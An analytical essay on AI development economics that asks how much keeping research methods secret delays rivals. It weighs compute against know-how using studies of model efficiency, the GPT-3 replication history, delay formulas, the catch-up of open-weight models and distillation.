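Many leading developers have since stopped publishing their methods, so later models offer a comparison in which know-how does vary. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They tried to separate the effect of compute on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from the effects of shared progress and of each developer's own techniques:

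ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score as a fraction and C is its training compute, calculated as 6ND. The "period" term covers improvements that all developers share over time, and the "developer" term measures how much better or worse a developer's models do than expected from their compute and date. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, so a developer whose term is 0.79 higher than another's can match the other's score with a tenth of the compute.

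Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Below the frontier, developers varied widely in how efficiently they used it. The researchers estimate that, compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Efficiency could also vary greatly among one company's models. After allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

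Differences this large suggest that unshared know-how can give a developer the same advantage as a great deal of extra compute, which we could not have learned from the models of 2021. But the developer term includes more than secret methods. Some companies train small models with the help of larger "teacher" models, and 6ND leaves out the compute used for the teacher. Some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency may therefore come from compute that the formula doesn't count.

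Compute's high share of the improvement at the frontier has a similar weakness to the 2021 comparison, because it depends on how much each factor varied. Frontier compute in the data grew about 5,000-fold, while shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5. If compute had grown less, know-how would have explained more of the improvement. The growth in compute may also be overstated, because Mertens and colleagues take Llama 2 70B as the best model of their first period, which ended in September 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, that March.

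Among groups that already had OpenAI's recipe and wanted to use it, access to compute did much to determine which ones could match GPT-3 in 2021. The evidence does not support the broader claim that compute was the larger barrier. Compute was close to necessary, because no known group made a model as good as GPT-3 with much less than 1e23 FLOP. But it was not sufficient, since Google had enough chips and still came late, and every successful group also needed skilled engineers.

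## Does guarding research insights slow rivals?

Every group that tried to match GPT-3 could read OpenAI's papers, so the 2021 record cannot show how much slower those groups would have been without the papers. A rival that lacks a compute-saving insight needs more chips to get the same result, and the time it takes to get them gives a rough estimate of the delay. OpenAI later stopped publishing the methods behind its best models, and other developers reproduced some of those methods anyway, so these later cases can be used to check the estimate.

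### What could OpenAI have hidden in 2020?

OpenAI announced GPT-3 and published the finding that language models keep improving as they grow, but it did not release the trained parameters or the software that divided the training over its cluster.

Hiding the software probably delayed rivals by less than a year. Nvidia published comparable tools 11 months after the GPT-3 paper, and DeepMind and Huawei had their own. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a similar, smaller case. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive, but determined users could find a substitute online.

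The parameters were much harder to replace, since a rival had to repeat the whole training run to get its own. Publishing the paper and withholding the parameters made sense for OpenAI if the paper contained no important new insight. Shevlane reports that some researchers who worried about the risks of AI rejected that assumption. They thought the paper was riskier than the parameters of a single model, because it showed many onlookers that large amounts of compute and data produce impressive capabilities, and so gave well-funded labs a reason to build better models.

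EleutherAI's co-founder Connor Leahy held this view strongly. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane records Leahy saying that researchers had widely considered scaling "a very silly thing to do" before GPT-3, and that this had usefully slowed the field. "OpenAI just torched all of that," he added. He still helped lead EleutherAI's attempt to copy GPT-3, because he wanted researchers with few resources to be able to study such models.

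Scaling was a valuable secret because its success surprised most observers, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. It is less clear that hiding the result would have made AI safer. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* describes the fear that OpenAI's papers would start an arms race, but also gives the counter-argument that, without the papers, the same money might have gone into approaches such as reverse-engineering the neocortex, which could be more likely to lead to dangerous AI.

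OpenAI tried to limit attention to GPT-3. An employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron said the company delayed the paper partly out of concern about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the wide-ranging abilities of a human. The researchers also tried to write "a really big, dull paper" and gave little prominence to examples of the model's writing. Cameron conceded that a delay of a few months "doesn't really count", and said it was stressful to wait when another lab might publish first.

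The company then undid much of this by selling access. In June 2020 it opened a trial version of its online service. Google searches for the model peaked in the week of 19 July, when early users were showing that it could write working software. The paper had come out nearly two months earlier. A company has to show its product to attract customers, so it cannot hide for long that such a product is possible.

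### How long does a secret delay a rival?

Suppose that a secret insight makes a developer's compute go m times as far. A rival without the insight needs m times as much compute for the same result. If the rival's compute grows g-fold each year, it closes the gap after t years, when g^t = m. Taking logarithms gives:

t = log m / log g

DeepMind's 2022 finding about how to balance model size and training text at first seemed to cut the compute needed by a factor of three. A rival whose compute grows fivefold a year would make up for not knowing it in log 3 / log 5 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. With the corrected factor of 1.6, the delay is three and a half months.

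Fivefold growth a year is fast but realistic for a leading developer. Shevlane cites an estimate that the compute used for the most advanced AI systems grew about ten-billion-fold between 2010 and 2022, or nearly sevenfold a year. Most rivals cannot increase their compute that fast, so a secret delays them longer, as the table shows.

| Value of the insight (m) | Compute grows 5-fold a year | Compute doubles each year | Compute grows by 20% a year |
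|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.5 months | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 3 | 8 months | 19 months | 6 years |
| 10 | 17 months | 3.3 years | 12.6 years |

Even a very valuable insight delays a fast-growing rival by only a year or two. As g approaches 1, however, log g approaches zero, so the delay grows without limit. A rival that cannot add chips can never make up for a missing insight by waiting. EleutherAI came close to this position. By December 2020 it was ready to give up on a model of GPT-3's size. The cloud company CoreWeave offered help, but in April 2021 Leahy told Shevlane that the hundreds of GPUs CoreWeave had ordered were not arriving.

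Export controls, such as the American restrictions of August 2022, should make secrets delay rivals for longer. If such rules slow the growth of a Chinese developer's compute from fivefold to twofold a year, withholding an insight that cuts compute needs by a factor of three delays that developer by 19 months instead of eight. Export controls and secrecy make each other more effective, provided that the controls do slow compute growth and the secret is kept.

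The formula assumes that nobody leaks the insight and that the rival does not discover it independently but can buy more chips. A leak or a rediscovery ends the delay early, while a chip shortage prolongs it. If rivals would have found out within six months that scaling works, in line with Cottier's best guess, secrecy could have delayed them by at most six months, however few chips they had.

### Is an insight worth as much to a small rival?

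The formula also assumes that an insight has the same value at every scale, and recent research contradicts this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines two major improvements in how developers train language models: the change from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, which GPT-3 uses, and the change from OpenAI's scaling advice to DeepMind's. Both brought larger savings at larger scales. The paper concludes that frontier developers have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while algorithms have helped smaller developers only about as much as better hardware has.

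An extreme example shows what this could mean for secrecy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a model in which algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. A leader with A = 100 and T = 100 has a capability of 10,000. A rival with the same compute but older algorithms, at A = 10, reaches only 1,000, so not knowing the leader's secrets lowers its capability by a factor of ten. A small rival with T = 10 reaches 100 whether its algorithms are at 10 or 100, so it loses nothing by not knowing the secrets, because it lacks the compute to use them.

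Real insights probably lie between this case and a constant multiplier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that an improvement of the kind Gundlach and colleagues describe raises the exponent in a scaling law, so its multiplier keeps growing with compute. If the multiplier rose with the fifth root of compute, for example, an insight that saved nothing at some small scale would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 at ten times that scale and by a factor of four at a thousand times.

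A shortage of chips therefore has two opposite effects on how much a rival loses when a lab keeps an insight secret. The rival takes longer to make up for any given multiplier, but the multiplier is smaller at the scale where the rival works. Withholding an insight that helps only in very large runs does the most harm to a large competitor, which could have used it at once. A university group would lose less from not knowing that insight than from not knowing a trick that works on a hundred chips.

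Access to chips also affects whether a rival can rediscover the insight. If a method shows its advantage only in large runs, a group that tests it on small models may discard it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that limits on compute, including any caused by regulation, make it harder to find efficiency gains as well as to use them. By this reasoning, export controls could slow research into algorithms in the country they target.

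The link between scale and insight may partly reflect what researchers looked for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that developers may have found methods suited to large scales because they were scaling up, and that they might look elsewhere if their compute stopped growing. A rival under export controls has the same incentive to look for different improvements, and could find methods the leaders had no reason to seek.

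### How quickly did rivals reproduce reasoning models?

The best-known recent test began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI showed that the approach worked but did not publish its training method.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its own reasoning model, R1, only four months later, in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning problems, calls R1 the first really capable open-weight reasoning model (one whose parameters anyone can download), though it had not fully caught up. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no open-weight model matched it until Meta's Llama 3 405B, more than a year later.

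The difference between the two delays suggests that a secret method spread faster than the ability to pay for a very large training run. But these are only two cases, and GPT-4 also involved undisclosed methods, so compute alone does not explain its longer lead.

DeepSeek needed little extra compute, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives these scores and Epoch's estimates of training compute for several models. Epoch labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

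| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 FLOP | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3e24 FLOP | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0e24 FLOP | 142 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6e25 FLOP | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2e24 FLOP | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8e24 FLOP | 148 |

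The updated R1 scored nine points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, with only about a fifth more compute. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores do not overlap. The new training method must account for most of that gain, and a rival that had not worked out the method would have needed more chips to gain the same nine points.

DeepSeek's record also shows how the delay formula can fail. The compute behind its main models rose from 3.3e24 to 4.2e24 FLOP in a little over 11 months, or about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a secret worth a threefold increase in compute should delay a company by more than four years. Yet DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within a point of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, released less than eight months earlier. DeepSeek must have found the important insights itself or got them, or their results, from others.

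Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a similar case. It came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about a tenth of the estimated compute. All four Chinese models in the table used less than a third of GPT-4's compute. This is consistent with a chip shortage, but the figures cover only the training of the finished model, not experiments, and Epoch's estimates don't show how many chips either company had.

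A model can also score well without being a useful product. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think this changed only in the summer of 2026 with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. Reproducing the basic method took four months, but by their account open developers needed about another year and a half to make a model that could compete for the same customers.

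### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch has also measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, compared with three months in Epoch's previous estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

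The four-month figure depends on a generous standard for catching up. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. The gap grows to six months if the open model must score strictly higher. The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

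Other measurements give lags from about three to seven months.

| What was measured | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures for furniture assembly and cybersecurity come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The shortest lag comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's score of 51. By the time GLM-5.2 reached that score, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60.

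These lags are probably too short. Developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. At that ratio, Epoch's four months would become nearly eight. Some of the difference could come from how evaluators run the private tests, since they often rely on outside companies to run the Chinese models, and these companies may do it badly. Closed developers also sometimes keep their best models to themselves, which hides part of their lead.

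Secrecy can explain only some of the lag, because a developer that knew every secret but had fewer chips would still trail, and would need time to train and release its model. The lag also limits how well secrecy can have worked, since whatever the closed labs kept secret between 2023 and 2026 did not stop developers with much less compute from matching their scores within about half a year.

### Do faster discoveries make secrets more valuable?

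The value of keeping secrets also depends on how fast a leading lab makes new discoveries, and estimates of this rate differ enormously. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues attribute to shared progress amounts to about 3.4-fold a year.

They also looked for the smallest model that could score 15% on the MMLU-Pro test, after correcting for lucky guesses. Among the major developers, the compute needed for that score fell 50-fold between January 2023 and March 2025 at the latest, or at least sixfold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or at least sixtyfold a year.

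The estimates differ partly because the 7.5-fold figure describes an average model, while the others follow the most efficient model available at each date. Some of those efficient models may also have been trained with the help of larger "teacher" models, which may explain why small models improved so much in these data when Gundlach and colleagues found little progress at small scales. Their study covered methods for the initial training on large amounts of text, while test scores also reflect everything a developer does afterwards.

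For secrecy, however, the rate of discovery matters less than one might expect. Suppose a leading lab makes discoveries continuously, and a rival learns of each one r years later. The rival always works with knowledge that is r years out of date. If discoveries make compute a times as effective every year, this is a handicap of a^r. The rival's effective compute grows by g × a each year, because it gets both more chips and the leader's older insights. Putting these into the delay formula gives:

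delay = r × log a / (log g + log a)

The table shows the result if each insight takes six months to reach the rival. The 1.3-fold growth in the last column is DeepSeek's rate.

| Yearly gain from insights (a) | Rival's compute grows 5-fold a year | Rival's compute grows 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | 2.6 months | 4.9 months |
| 6-fold | 3.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 60-fold | 4.3 months | 5.6 months |

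The delay is between two and a half and six months across the whole range of estimates. It cannot exceed the six months that an insight takes to spread. If insights took a year to spread, every delay in the table would double. A lab that wants a longer lead would gain more from doubling the time its insights take to spread than from doubling its rate of discovery.

This calculation assumes that a rival is passive and eventually learns everything. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* lists several advantages that might never spread, including proprietary data and techniques that work only with one company's combination of models, hardware and software. These could slow followers considerably. But the paper argues that followers still catch up in the long run unless progress shared across the field stops altogether.

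### Can a rival learn from the model itself?

Even if a developer keeps its methods secret, rivals can copy some of its model's abilities through distillation. A rival sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones, without needing to know how the developer trained the original.

OpenAI's customers could not inspect GPT-3's parameters, but they could save whatever the model wrote, and a rival could use that text to copy it. Shevlane discusses this as "model stealing" and suggests that developers limit how many questions each user can ask. A limit makes copying slower and more expensive, although a determined rival could spread its questions over many accounts. A tight limit would also drive away paying customers, who send many questions for legitimate reasons.

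Distillation weakens both kinds of barrier. It lets a rival get some of the benefit of an insight without discovering it, and some of the benefit of the original developer's compute without paying for it. The rival still needs chips to train its own model, and the original model must exist first, so distillation is better suited to following a leader than to overtaking one.

Distillation also makes the recent evidence harder to interpret. When a company with few chips nearly matches a leading model within six months, it may have rediscovered the leader's methods or distilled the leader's model by training on its answers. Scores and compute estimates look the same in both cases. If distillation explains much of how rivals catch up, methods may be staying secret for longer than the lag between leading and open-weight models suggests, but keeping them secret is also doing less to slow rivals.

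### How strong is the case for secrecy?

Most early supporters of secrecy wanted to slow the whole field. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, decided to publish less, largely because it did not want its research to "spark capability advances". Leahy's complaint about GPT-3 rests on the same reasoning. This argument is strongest for a finding that changes what other labs try to do, as scaling did, because it can redirect far more compute than its discoverer owns.

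Companies also have a commercial reason not to publish. Mertens and colleagues estimate that company-specific effects account for 14% to 18% of the differences in performance among the models they studied. The share reaches 34% in one of their narrower comparisons. Company-specific techniques mattered somewhat more on a test of difficult mathematics, perhaps because some developers had concentrated on that subject. A company with such an advantage would lose part of it by publishing, although the estimate also includes things rivals could not easily copy from a paper, such as skilled engineers.

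An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Robin described compute as the scarcest input to GPT-3 and the one that contributed most. Robin considered the data and the algorithm "less big of a deal". Robin contrasted this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, which depended more on secret methods. Secrecy may therefore matter more for some kinds of AI than for others, and it mattered relatively little for GPT-3.

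The history of OpenAI's models supports Robin. With both GPT-2 and GPT-3, the company published a paper and at first withheld the largest model. Others released open copies of GPT-2 within four to seven months, but nobody had released an open copy of GPT-3 by February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained it. OpenAI was similarly open about both methods, so the longer delay must have come mainly from GPT-3's scale, which made it much more expensive and harder to engineer.

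Cameron called the compute barrier to matching GPT-3 "tiny" and expected it to last "a year, at best". Robin thought the barrier would grow if experiments came to cost billions of dollars, because no cloud provider would give away that much compute as a favour.

Mertens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They attribute a large share of frontier performance to compute, rising from 77% in their first period to 88% in their last. In another calculation, growth in compute was enough to account for the entire improvement at the frontier. They think a company or country is unlikely to stay in the lead without better access to compute than its rivals, which suggests that good secrets would not make up for having too few chips.

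Shevlane also notes that a developer cannot take back what it has published, and that even a selected group of recipients may pass it on. But he thinks blanket secrecy is usually unnecessary, because some information about a model is very valuable to society and of little use for copying the model. For example, a developer could let outside researchers test how its model works without giving them the parameters or the training code.

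Both sides of the argument depend on how fast compute grows. Mertens and colleagues doubt that its recent growth can continue. If it slows, they expect progress at the frontier to depend more on algorithms. Secrets would then delay rivals for longer, as the formula shows, and would account for more of the difference between developers.
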